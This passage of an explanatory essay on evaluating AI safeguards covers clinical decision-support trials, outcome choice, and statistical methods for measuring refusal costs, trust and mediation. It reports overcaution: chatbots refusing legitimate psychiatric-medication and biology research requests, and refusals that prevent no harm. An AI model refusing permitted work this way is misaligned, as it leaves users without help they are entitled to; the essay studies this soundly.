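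It also shows that patients were less likely to go elsewhere for more care when their clinicians had prescribed something inappropriate (7.9%) than when they had received only appropriate drugs (12.3%). The researchers think patients were reacting to whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. A constraint that blocked unnecessary prescriptions could therefore send more patients elsewhere, and a clinic that measured its success by loyalty would count that as a failure even if care had improved.

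A count of errors also leaves out how long visits take. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without. For a clinician who sees patients one after another, that would mean about a fifth fewer patients an hour. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

### The trial that followed patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Medicine*) tested how AI Consult affected patient outcomes. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. It was cluster-randomised, meaning that whole groups of patients were assigned at random. Of the clinical officers, who treat patients but don't have a medical degree, 52 had the tool and 51 did not, and each patient counted in the group of the officer who saw them.

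The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This covered return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned care at a higher level, and safety events ranging from a missed diagnosis to death. Staff who did not know which officers had the tool phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of family physicians judged each reported event.

| | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
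|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | | | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | | | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| High patient satisfaction | | | 1.02 (0.70 to 1.49) |

The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not. An odds ratio of 0.77 means the odds were 23% lower with the tool.

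Reviewers clearly preferred the notes of officers who had AI Consult. The software let those officers copy its suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may be the AI's own wording. Their handling of particular conditions, such as whether they used antibiotics correctly for patients with a fever, was not clearly better, though some of these patient groups were small. The median patient satisfaction score was 4 in both groups. Patients never saw the tool, so they had little reason to rate their care differently.

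### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The raw percentages show slightly more failures with AI Consult, while the adjusted odds ratio shows fewer. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives only the raw percentages, 2.2% with AI Consult and 2.0% without. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a 23% decrease. Both articles explain that the difference was not statistically significant, but they would give readers opposite impressions of whether failures rose or fell.

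The likely reason is that the two groups drew patients from the clinics in different proportions. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the AI group can have a higher failure rate even if the tool helps. An example with two invented clinics shows how this works.

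| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 fail (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 fail (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 fail (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 fail (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 fail (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 fail (1.75%) |

The tool reduces failures at each clinic but seems to raise them overall. This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, also occurred with the approval step at well-run and badly run firms. Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for it with a model that allows each clinic and officer to have their own underlying failure rate, so it mostly compares patients at the same clinic.

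The adjusted figure, which was the trial's main analysis, is the better guide to the tool's effect. Estimates for individual clinics favoured the tool at 14 of the 16, but this is weaker support than it sounds because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all clinics.

Even the adjusted figure is inconclusive, because its interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. The researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which would be a large effect for a tool that gives advice. Under their assumptions about clustering, detecting a 23% reduction would take roughly 40,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000. The paper gives a figure above 100,000 for modest changes in rare events. The trial therefore makes a large benefit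 unlikely, but it doesn't show that there is no benefit.

Both studies compare AI Consult with no AI Consult (C − N), so neither measures a constraint effect or can show whether leaving clinicians in control made the tool more useful. That control could matter, because reviewers found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of the earlier version's responses. To measure its effect, Penda would need to compare the tool with a version that has fewer limits. For example, the AI could enter its recommended tests and drugs into the record by default, leaving the clinician to delete any that were wrong. An ethics committee might reasonably reject this for drugs but allow it for simple tests.

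### Checking the notes against the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether better notes mean better decisions, using patient visits in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined each patient and drafted a care plan, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined the same patient independently, provided the actual treatment, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The study covered 660 visits, and the labels for the physicians' ratings were properly randomised in 491 of them.

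The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and overwhelmingly said that the feedback helped. Academic physicians who read the notes afterwards preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had seen the patients found little or no improvement, and the revised plans were no closer to these physicians' own plans than the originals were.

The feedback led health workers to drop laboratory tests for malaria that would have come back negative, which saves money, but also to add tests for urinary infections and anaemia that would have come back negative. It did not significantly increase the number of cases they would have detected.

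One reason may be that the model had only the health workers' notes. If a health worker missed a symptom, the model could still make the plan more consistent with the note, and a reviewer with the same note would approve. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms the physician had recorded, its feedback improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

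The physicians' decisions are also an imperfect standard, since a good plan can differ from theirs. The health workers also knew that their plans would not affect anyone's treatment, which may have made them less careful. Still, the study used the same patients throughout, and the result changed with the reviewer's source of information. This is a good reason to doubt that care in Nairobi improved as much as the notes did.

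### Choosing and fixing a primary outcome

The primary outcome is the one measure on which a study's main conclusion will rest. Researchers need to choose it before they see the results, because the more measures they test, the more likely it is that at least one will appear statistically significant by chance. If a constraint has no effect on any of five unrelated measures, the probability that at least one will appear significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

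When choosing what to measure, researchers should start with the final result people want from the system, such as recovery, unaided skill or finished work. They then need to estimate how many participants it would take to detect the smallest effect that would change a decision. If a clinic would keep a safeguard that prevented one in ten treatment failures, a trial that can detect an effect only when failures fall by half is too small.

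When the final result is too rare, a proxy may be the only practical choice. Agweyu and colleagues call the right outcome for a general medical tool an open question, because measures for a single disease miss most of what the tool does and trials that measure deaths need enormous samples. A good compromise is a measure that neither the AI nor the constraint can change directly, such as the laboratory tests and second examinations in Kano, or an exam that pupils sit without AI.

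Penda's "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which AI Consult's last signal was red, would be a poor primary outcome for a trial of the tool. The AI calculates the rate from the notes, and a clinician may be able to turn a signal green by writing more. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other. It is informative, because physicians found treatment errors more often in visits that ended in red (68%) than in green (34%). Managers used it to coach clinicians, and it is suitable for checking whether staff respond to alerts.

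The outcome measure also has to include the harm a constraint prevents and the work it holds up. Suppose programmers close 26 tasks a month with an unconstrained coding agent and 24 when the agent needs approval for risky commands. The approval step seems to reduce output by two tasks. But if 5 of the 26 and 1 of the 24 later have to be reopened because something broke, 21 tasks stay finished without the approval step and 23 with it. A study that counted only breakages would be biased in favor of constraints, because an agent that did nothing would get a perfect score.

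The plan should fix the outcome in enough detail that two analysts with the same data would get the same answer. For the coding agent, the outcome might be tasks closed within eight weeks and not reopened in the following 30 days, taken from the company's ordinary records for every programmer assigned to either version. The plan should also name the adjustments, such as for team or clinic, because adjusting can change the direction of the estimate, as it did in the Nairobi trial.

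Researchers sometimes have to change their plans, and they can do so openly. In Kano, a software error at first caused physicians always to see the unassisted plan before the revised one. Abaluck and colleagues corrected the error when they discovered it and publicly registered their decision to use only the later visits for the physicians' ratings. They kept all 660 visits for comparisons that did not depend on the order, such as comparisons with the laboratory tests.

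## Costs that fall on a small share of requests

Researchers can choose a good outcome to measure and still miss the harm a constraint does if they average the results over all users. A chatbot's safety filter may do nothing in 99 conversations out of 100. In the hundredth, someone asks which antidepressants are dangerous to combine, gets a refusal and closes the window. That person may be much worse off, but the average over all conversations hardly changes.

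### How an average hides a large loss

If a constraint makes no difference to the requests it doesn't act on, then

average effect = share of requests affected × average effect on those requests

Suppose a filter refuses 1% of conversations, and a refusal lowers the chance that the user sends another message by 10 percentage points. Across all conversations, the fall is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 points. This is dilution, and it makes real costs very hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, a trial needs about

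n = 16 × variance / d²

conversations in each arm. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is 0.25 when half the answers are yes, and smaller otherwise. Detecting a fall of 0.1 points therefore takes 16 × 0.25 / 0.001² = 4 million conversations per arm. A company that compares 100,000 conversations with another 100,000 will almost always find no significant difference, even though the filter is driving people away.

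Benchmark averages can also obscure refusals that affect a small share of requests. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested models on 610 mental-health conversations. Claude Opus 5 returned an empty refusal in 10 of them (1.6%), which scored near or below zero. Excluding those 10 raised its average to 0.631, still within the original confidence interval. If each refusal had scored exactly zero, the average including them would have been about 0.621. But the refusals were concentrated in questions about psychiatric medication and requests written as if by clinicians, so a psychiatrist would encounter them far more than 1.6% of the time.

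Other professions can face higher refusal rates. In *RefusalBench* (2026), three models refused more than half of the biology prompts written as legitimate research requests. If biologists made one in 500 of a chatbot's requests, refusing half of theirs would add only 0.1 percentage points to its overall refusal rate. A company should therefore report refusal rates separately for the groups most likely to be refused.

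Dilution hides benefits as well, for example when a constraint prevents a rare accident.

### Comparing only the affected requests

A triggered analysis solves this problem by comparing the arms only on requests where the constraint acts, or would have acted if switched on. Among these requests the effect is the full 10 points, so each arm needs only 16 × 0.25 / 0.1² = 400 of them. If the filter acts on 1% of conversations, the study needs 40,000 conversations per arm instead of 4 million.

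The affected conversations in the constrained arm are the ones the filter refused. To find their counterparts in the unconstrained arm, the company has to run the filter there too, logging what it would have refused but letting the answer through. The table shows what such a log might contain.

| | Constrained arm | Unconstrained arm |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Filter triggered | 400, refused | 400, answered and logged |
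| Users who continued, filter triggered | 160 (40%) | 200 (50%) |
| Users who continued, filter not triggered | 19,800 (50%) | 19,800 (50%) |
| Users who continued, all conversations | 19,960 (49.9%) | 20,000 (50.0%) |

Without the silent filter, analysts would have to compare refused conversations with ordinary ones, but people who make sensitive requests may behave differently from other users however the chatbot responds.

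The log should record the first request in each conversation that triggers the filter. After a refusal, people reword their questions or give up, so later requests in the two arms are no longer comparable. Counting those later requests would repeat the mistake of selecting cases by something the treatment has changed. Users in both arms have the same experience up to the first trigger, so first triggers should be about equally common in each. A large imbalance suggests a fault in the logging.

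A company can't run a constraint silently if it has trained the constraint into the model. It can have the constrained model draft an answer to every request in both arms, record whether each draft is a refusal, and show the drafts only to users in the constrained arm. This takes more computing but identifies the affected requests in the same way.

A triggered analysis assumes that the constraint doesn't affect other requests. That is wrong if the filter slows down every answer, or if people learn what not to ask. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, note that refusals can affect both which models people use and whether they make risky requests. Some users may leave entirely. A trial that keeps each person in one arm for several weeks can capture some of these effects in its overall average, so researchers should report that average too.

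Getting permission is often the hardest problem, because the model in the unconstrained arm answers requests that the company has decided to refuse. That may be acceptable for violent fiction, but not for instructions that could get someone killed. Many businesses also rent a model from an AI lab and cannot change what it refuses.

### When the same request gets different answers

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW* (short for "refusal aversion in the wild"), found a way to estimate the effect of refusals on users without running an experiment. Refusal aversion is users' tendency to stop after a refusal. The method relies on language models choosing their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request one time and answer it another. For example, one request for an invented episode based on the film *Encanto* appears word for word in ten conversations with a version of GPT-4 Turbo, which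 refused nine times and answered once.

Kireyev used two public collections of chat logs: LMSYS-Chat-1M, from a website where people try out different models, and WildChat, from a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models. He studied 15 models in 19 combinations of model and dataset, covering 354,127 conversations. A language model labelled each first answer as a refusal or not, and Kireyev measured whether the user then sent another message. He analysed only requests that an automated moderation tool had given more than a minimal risk score, because most refusals occur there.

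To compare like with like, he converted each request into a list of 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning, and added the risk score. One of his methods pairs refused requests directly with very similar ones that the same model answered. His main method uses all the conversations. It predicts how likely each user would be to continue after an answer, then compares the prediction with what happened:

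effect = [Σ over refused (Y − m) − Σ over answered w(Y − m)] / R

Y is 1 if the user sent another message and 0 if not, m is the predicted chance that the user continues after an answer, and R is the number of refused conversations. The weight w is e / (1 − e), where e is the estimated chance that the model refuses a similar request, so answered requests that look like refused ones count more.

In one of the refused *Encanto* conversations, m was 0.293 and the user left, which contributes 0 − 0.293 = −0.293 to the sum. In the answered one, m was 0.371 and the user also left. With e at 0.497, the weight is about 0.99, so this conversation contributes about +0.37. The answered user's departure suggests that the predictions for such requests were too high, and including it keeps a departure that might have happened anyway from being attributed to the refusal.

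The correction can be large. Users of the model Koala-13b were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but only 3 points less likely after adjustment. Most of the raw gap came from the kinds of requests the model refused.

Kireyev had enough data for a precise estimate in 13 of the 19 combinations.

| Model | Logs | Effect of a refusal on continuing, in points (95% interval) |
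|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | WildChat, risky sample | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | WildChat, risky sample | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | WildChat, risky sample | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general sample | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 (−12.7 to −1.4) |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky sample | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) |
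| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky sample | −4.9 (−11.5 to +1.8) |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 (−6.4 to +0.2) |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general sample | −1.0 (−2.4 to +0.4) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky sample | −0.2 (−0.7 to +0.3) |
| Llama-13b, no safety training | LMSYS | +0.3 (−1.2 to +1.8) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky sample | +8.2 (−5.9 to +22.2) |

Seven combinations showed a fall of about 3 to 17 points. In the other six, the effect was not clearly different from zero, but not all of their intervals rule out a large fall. The GPT-4.1-mini interval rules out a fall of more than 0.7 points, while the interval for GPT-4o-mini in the risky sample allows a fall of 11.5 points.

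These estimates also show how strong dilution is in practice. In the general sample for GPT-4o, 540 of 14,848 conversations (3.6%) were risky requests that the model refused. A loss of 7.6 points on each of these averages less than 0.3 points across the whole sample. An ordinary trial would need roughly half a million conversations per arm to detect a loss that small.

### How far to trust the estimates

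The method works only if chance decides which of two similar requests the model refuses. A hidden difference, such as a tone that the numerical summary misses, could affect both the refusal and the user's patience. Kireyev calculated that for four of the seven combinations that showed a cost, such a difference would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal between matched requests before the result stopped being significant. For the other three, a smaller effect on the odds would be enough.

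He also repeated the analysis with refusal labels from a second model. All seven estimates except the one for Vicuna-13b remained significant, though their intervals don't account for the same person appearing many times. Adding the date of each conversation changed the estimates by at most 0.13 points in the three largest WildChat samples he checked.

Repeated users matter most for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the one model whose users seemed clearly more likely to continue after a refusal. If every conversation came from a different person, the interval would run from +6.0 to +10.3, which would suggest that refusals increase engagement. Allowing for repeated users widens the interval to include zero. When Kireyev matched only requests from different people, the estimate fell to +1.9. Of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal, 78% repeated the refused request or pushed harder for it, so these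 users continued because they hadn't got what they wanted.

Continuing to chat is a poor measure of usefulness, because across all 13 combinations most messages after a refusal were further attempts at the same request. Kireyev concludes that his negative estimates probably understate the loss of satisfied use. But a user who leaves may find the answer elsewhere in seconds, or may be better off without it.

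The logs run from April 2023 to July 2025, so the models are old. Newer ones often give a partial answer where older ones refused outright. The estimated cost falls from 17.4 to 9.8 points across the three GPT-4 versions, though the intervals overlap. The users were mostly enthusiasts and testers, and GPT-4o's cost was more than twice as high in the general sample as in the risky one, so a company can't assume a model's figure applies to its own customers.

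The method also can't measure a constraint that always refuses the same requests. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky requests, often so predictably that it had answered few similar ones for comparison, and Kireyev had to leave the model out of the main results. To measure a strict filter, a company would still need a trial with a silent log.

### Votes and ratings

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) examines what people think of refusals through 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a request to two models and vote for the better answer. Pasch trained a classifier to separate refusals on ethical grounds from technical ones, such as those caused by having no access to live prices, and it was right 88% of the time.

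Ethical refusals made up 2.7% of answers and won 8% of their comparisons, compared with 36% for normal answers and 16% for technical refusals. (Many comparisons end in a tie.) Ethical refusals won 4% of the time against normal answers. After adjusting for the models involved and for the length and relevance of the answers, Pasch estimated the penalty at about 37 points, which is about one point when averaged over all answers.

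A vote compares two answers to the same request, which removes one source of bias in the chat logs. But it measures what people like, and someone who wanted a cruel joke about a colleague will vote for the model that wrote it. Pasch found some sign that voters consider whether a refusal is justified. Refusals won 11% of the time when OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the request and 7% when it had not. The tool left 70% of the refused requests unflagged, and many of these involved things like light-hearted jokes or cheating in video games. Much of the lost usefulness may therefore come from refusals that prevent no harm.

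The wording of a refusal also affects user satisfaction. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated 3,840 answers. Participants received a request and a harmless or malicious motive for making it. For example, they might ask for classic jokes as a humorist compiling a coffee-table book. Full answers scored about 5.5 out of 7 for satisfaction. The table shows the estimated drop for each alternative.

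| Response | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −3.45 |
| Refusal that suggests another topic | −2.74 |
| Refusal with an explanation | −2.68 |
| Partial answer with general information only | −1.41 |

The motive made almost no difference to satisfaction. Partial answers lowered satisfaction less than half as much as flat refusals did, which fits OpenAI's finding that safe-completions seem more helpful than refusals. But participants were playing a role and didn't need the information. Zheng and colleagues also defined a partial answer as one that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague. Someone with a real problem might be pleased with such an answer and only later discover that it was no use.

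In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied the number of refusals. Each of 599 participants read 18 answers to general-knowledge questions, and none, two or four of those answers were refusals. Some refusals came with a reason, such as conflicting information. The refusals were meant to avoid errors rather than prevent misuse, but they too withheld an answer to protect the user.

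Participants were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. They preferred wrong answers to refusals even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the correct ones. A constraint that replaced errors with refusals would therefore lower satisfaction, even if it kept people from acting on false information.

Giving a reason raised satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5 when there were two refusals. When there were four, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which may have been due to chance. Refusals that seem acceptable in a short test may therefore become irritating to someone who gets them every day.

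Participants' final ratings of the system as a whole did not differ significantly between the groups. The average rating of individual answers was more sensitive. It was 3.38 in the group without refusals, and replacing two of 18 answers with refusals rated 1.91 should lower it by (2/18) × (3.38 − 1.91) = 0.16. Nahar and colleagues found that same difference, and it only just reached statistical significance. A researcher who had collected only the final ratings could have concluded that refusals made no difference to users.

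### Why "no significant increase" does not mean free

Companies sometimes report that a safeguard caused no significant increase in refusals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system in which separate models screen both users' requests to the assistant Claude and Claude's answers for dangerous content. On real traffic, the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in 5,000, which was "not statistically significant in a random sample of 5,000 conversations".

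With a small enough sample, almost any safeguard will look free, because a real increase in refusals will rarely reach statistical significance.

In a non-inferiority test, researchers assume a safeguard is unacceptable unless the data show otherwise. They first set a margin, the largest loss of usefulness they would accept. They conclude that the safeguard is acceptable only if the whole confidence interval for that loss lies below the margin. A small sample makes the test harder to pass because it widens the interval.

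Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the refusal rate without the classifiers. If it was 1%, and Anthropic compared 5,000 conversations with the classifiers and 5,000 without, the 95% interval for the increase in refusals would run from about −0.05 to +0.81 percentage points.

| Largest acceptable increase | Upper end of the interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.81 | Not shown to be acceptable |
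| 1 point | 0.81 | Acceptable |

Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results, because the same data can pass or fail depending on it. They should base it on what users can tolerate. On these assumptions, a comparison of this size would detect a real increase of 0.38 points less than half the time.

Running the classifiers over a single set of conversations and counting the extra refusals would be much more precise. If they added 19 in 5,000, the interval would be roughly 0.2% to 0.6%. The safeguard would still fail a test with a margin of 0.5 points, but it would be clear that it added some refusals.

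Anthropic later treated the increase as a real drawback. Its *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the first version made Claude somewhat more likely to refuse harmless questions, which frustrated users. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by researchers at the company, the refusal rate of 0.38% and the extra computing "limited the deployment viability" of the system. Its successor has a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic, which is 500 refusals per million conversations instead of 3,800.

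None of these figures shows how a refusal affects the person who receives it. A non-inferiority test can measure that, but not if researchers apply it to an average over all conversations. A filter that refuses 1% of conversations and changes nothing else can lower the overall continuation rate by at most 1 percentage point, even if every refused user leaves. In the trial with 40,000 conversations per arm, the overall change is −0.1 points, with an interval from about −0.8 to +0.6, so the filter passes with a margin of 1 point. Among the 400 affected conversations in each arm, the change is −10 points, with an interval from about −17 to −3, so the filter fails even with a margin of 5 points.

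## Trust as a path from safety to use

A triggered analysis covers only the requests a constraint acts on, but people who know that an assistant has safeguards may use it more for everything else. A pharmacist who hears that a new assistant can't change a prescription without her signature may start asking it questions she used to look up by hand. The constraint makes her trust the assistant more and so use it more, which can raise the total benefit a study measures even if each use is worth slightly less. Announcing that the system is safe could have the same effect even if there were no constraint.

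Suppose a firm adds an approval step to its AI assistant and tells everyone about it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks done with the assistant | 40% | 60% |
| Minutes saved per use | 10 | 8 |
| Minutes saved per task, averaged over all tasks | 4.0 | 4.8 |

The average saving rises by 0.8 minutes per task, or 80 minutes per 100 tasks. This is a real gain if staff had been too wary and the assistant could already handle the extra 20 tasks well. It may not be if they now trust the assistant too much and accept wrong answers. One extra error that takes an hour to repair would reduce the gain to 20 minutes, and two would produce a net loss of 40 minutes.

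Even if the gain is real, it may not require an approval step. If good evidence of the assistant's accuracy had been enough for staff to use it on 60% of tasks, they would have saved 6.0 minutes per task without that step.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Trust is a mediator here, a variable on the causal path between the constraint and usefulness. It is an attitude, whereas reliance is what people do, a distinction that *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) takes from research on human factors. Let T(1) be a person's trust when the constraint is on and T(0) their trust when it is off. Let Y(c, t) be the benefit they get when the constraint is on (c = 1) or off (c = 0) and their trust is t. Then

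total effect = E[Y(1, T(1)) − Y(0, T(0))]

direct effect = E[Y(1, T(0)) − Y(0, T(0))]

indirect effect = E[Y(1, T(1)) − Y(1, T(0))]

A constraint's total effect on benefit is the sum of an indirect effect, which works through trust, and a direct effect, which covers everything else. Both depend on Y(1, T(0)), the benefit someone would get from the constrained system if they trusted it as much as they would have trusted the unconstrained one. Nobody can observe this benefit when the constraint changes trust.

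In the example, suppose the approval step reduces the time saved per use by two minutes, to eight, and trust affects only how often people use the assistant. With their old level of trust, staff would use the constrained assistant for 40% of tasks and save 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 minutes per task. The direct effect is 3.2 − 4.0 = −0.8 minutes per task, and the indirect effect through trust is 4.8 − 3.2 = +1.6 minutes per task.

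The same averages could arise if the approval step added no delay. The original 40 tasks might still save 10 minutes each, while the extra 20 are less suited to AI and save only 4. The average saving per use would again be 8 minutes, but the direct effect would be zero and the whole gain indirect. The firm should look for a faster approval step in the first case, but in the second there is no delay to remove.

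### Why controlling for trust does not isolate the direct effect

A common shortcut is to measure trust with a survey and add it to a regression as a control variable:

Y = a + βC + γT + noise

C is 1 if the person's system has the constraint and 0 if not, and researchers read β as the constraint's direct effect. But the constraint affects trust, so controlling for trust repeats the mistake of conditioning on a post-treatment variable. Some people trust the constrained system only because of the constraint, and they may differ from those who would have trusted it anyway.

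In a hypothetical trial, each arm has 100 people, half of them experienced with AI and half beginners. Experienced users save 10 minutes per task and beginners save 4, regardless of the constraint or how much they trust the system. All the experienced users trust the system in both arms. None of the beginners trust the unconstrained system, but 30 of the 50 beginners in the other arm trust the constrained one.

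| | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| People who trust the system | 50 experienced | 50 experienced, 30 beginners |
| Their average saving | 10.0 minutes | 7.75 minutes |
| People who do not trust it | 50 beginners | 20 beginners |
| Their average saving | 4.0 minutes | 4.0 minutes |
| Average saving of everyone in the arm | 7.0 minutes | 7.0 minutes |

The regression would estimate a direct effect of −1.5 minutes and an indirect effect of +1.5, although both true effects are zero. Experience affects both trust and usefulness, so people who trust the system save more time even though trust itself saves them no time. Randomising the constraint doesn't solve this, because nobody randomised trust.

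The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, found that people who understood language models less well reported more trust in them for health information. If those people also benefit less, the same regression could show a direct benefit that the constraint doesn't have.

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, show what researchers would have to assume to separate the two effects. Their assumption, sequential ignorability, has two parts. First, among people with the same baseline characteristics, who gets the constraint must be as good as random. Second, among people with the same baseline characteristics in the same study arm, how much each person trusts the system must be as good as random.

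A randomised trial guarantees the first part but not the second. Imai and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which 136 students watched one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally, presented either as a matter of free speech or as a threat to public order. The original researchers thought the reports changed tolerance for the rally by changing how much students cared about public order. But political ideology could affect both concern for order and tolerance for the Klan, which would violate the second part of the assumption.

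In a trial of an AI constraint, researchers could measure experience beforehand and adjust for it. Errors are harder to deal with if the constraint reduces the number people see. Seeing fewer errors raises trust, and it also saves time whether or not trust changes. Because the constraint itself affects the number of errors, adjusting for that number doesn't make the assumption hold.

No data can confirm sequential ignorability, so Imai and colleagues recommend calculating how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to overturn the result. *Testing Mechanisms* (2024) shows how to test the narrower claim that the mediator accounts for the whole effect, without assuming that the mediator is as good as randomly assigned.

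### Labels, warnings and trust

Several experiments have tested parts of this path by changing what people see or read about an AI system while keeping its advice the same. Most concern labels and warnings, which don't limit what the system does, so they provide more evidence about announcements than about constraints.

A safety label might not raise trust. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it an adviser should invest. Each participant had a human adviser, an AI with no quality label, an AI with a certificate from the German testing agency TÜV, or an AI with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly.

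| | No label | Certificate | Mathematical proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 |
| Average investment | €51,700 | €54,500 | €56,000 |

Neither trust nor investment differed significantly between the three AI groups. People who trusted their adviser more also invested more, with a correlation of 0.46, but this doesn't show that a certificate would increase investment by raising trust. A modest effect on investment is still possible, since the interval for the difference between the proof and no label runs from roughly −€3,000 to +€12,000. But it probably didn't work through trust, which was slightly lower with the labels. The money was also imaginary, and the study didn't measure whether investing more was the right decision.

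Other features do raise trust, but not always for good reasons. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI-generated search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Reference links increased trust equally whether or not they were valid. Highlighting text to show the model's confidence lowered trust, whether that confidence was high or low. The study measured trust and willingness to share the answers, but not decisions based on them. If people do act on this trust, links will lead them to accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

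Certification may also make people less careful. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research in which certification reduced people's vigilance and raised their trust in a system before they had used it.

Trust can also change without much change in what people do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Everyone used the same chatbot, but some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. It did not reliably make people less sure they were in the right (−0.08, interval −0.19 to +0.03) or more willing to repair the relationship (+0.06, interval −0.05 to +0.17).

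The contrast is weaker than the title suggests, because −0.11 and −0.08 are almost the same size and only one was statistically significant. Still, a company that measured only trust would have overestimated how well the warning protected people.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar gap in their experiment with 500 people. Detailed information about the risks of using language models for health questions lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations compared with a generic disclaimer, but it did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on AI.

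### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

Researchers have to know when an AI's advice is right to find out whether people rely on it more wisely. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave about 400 people two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong, and counted only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

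One group saw ordinary advice. The others saw advice with a disclaimer that they should verify it, advice with uncertain words highlighted, or advice without the final answer, which they had to work out from the explanation. Leaving out the answer is a constraint, similar to a tutor that withholds solutions. The table converts the published rates to percentages.

| | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Difference |
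|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Final answer withheld | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Withholding the answer and highlighting both made people reject more wrong advice, but people also seemed to reject more right advice. Only the disclaimer improved on both counts. Bo and colleagues divide the acceptance rate for right advice by the rate for wrong advice, and the disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). The result is encouraging but fragile, because it comes from two questions and was the only one of twelve such comparisons to reach significance. The disclaimer did not clearly help in a second task, guessing how many beans were in a jar, and it did not significantly raise the share of correct final answers on the LSAT questions.

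Participants rated the advice as less helpful with all three changes, even the disclaimer that seemed to improve their judgement.

A cautious-looking display can also increase reliance. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Highlighting uncertain words made participants agree with the AI more often. Showing a separate uncertainty score for each step of the AI's reasoning made them less likely to check the answer elsewhere. Neither display reliably improved accuracy. The highlighting in Bo and colleagues' study seemed to have the opposite effect on agreement, so a company can't assume that a design will have the same effect in a different task.

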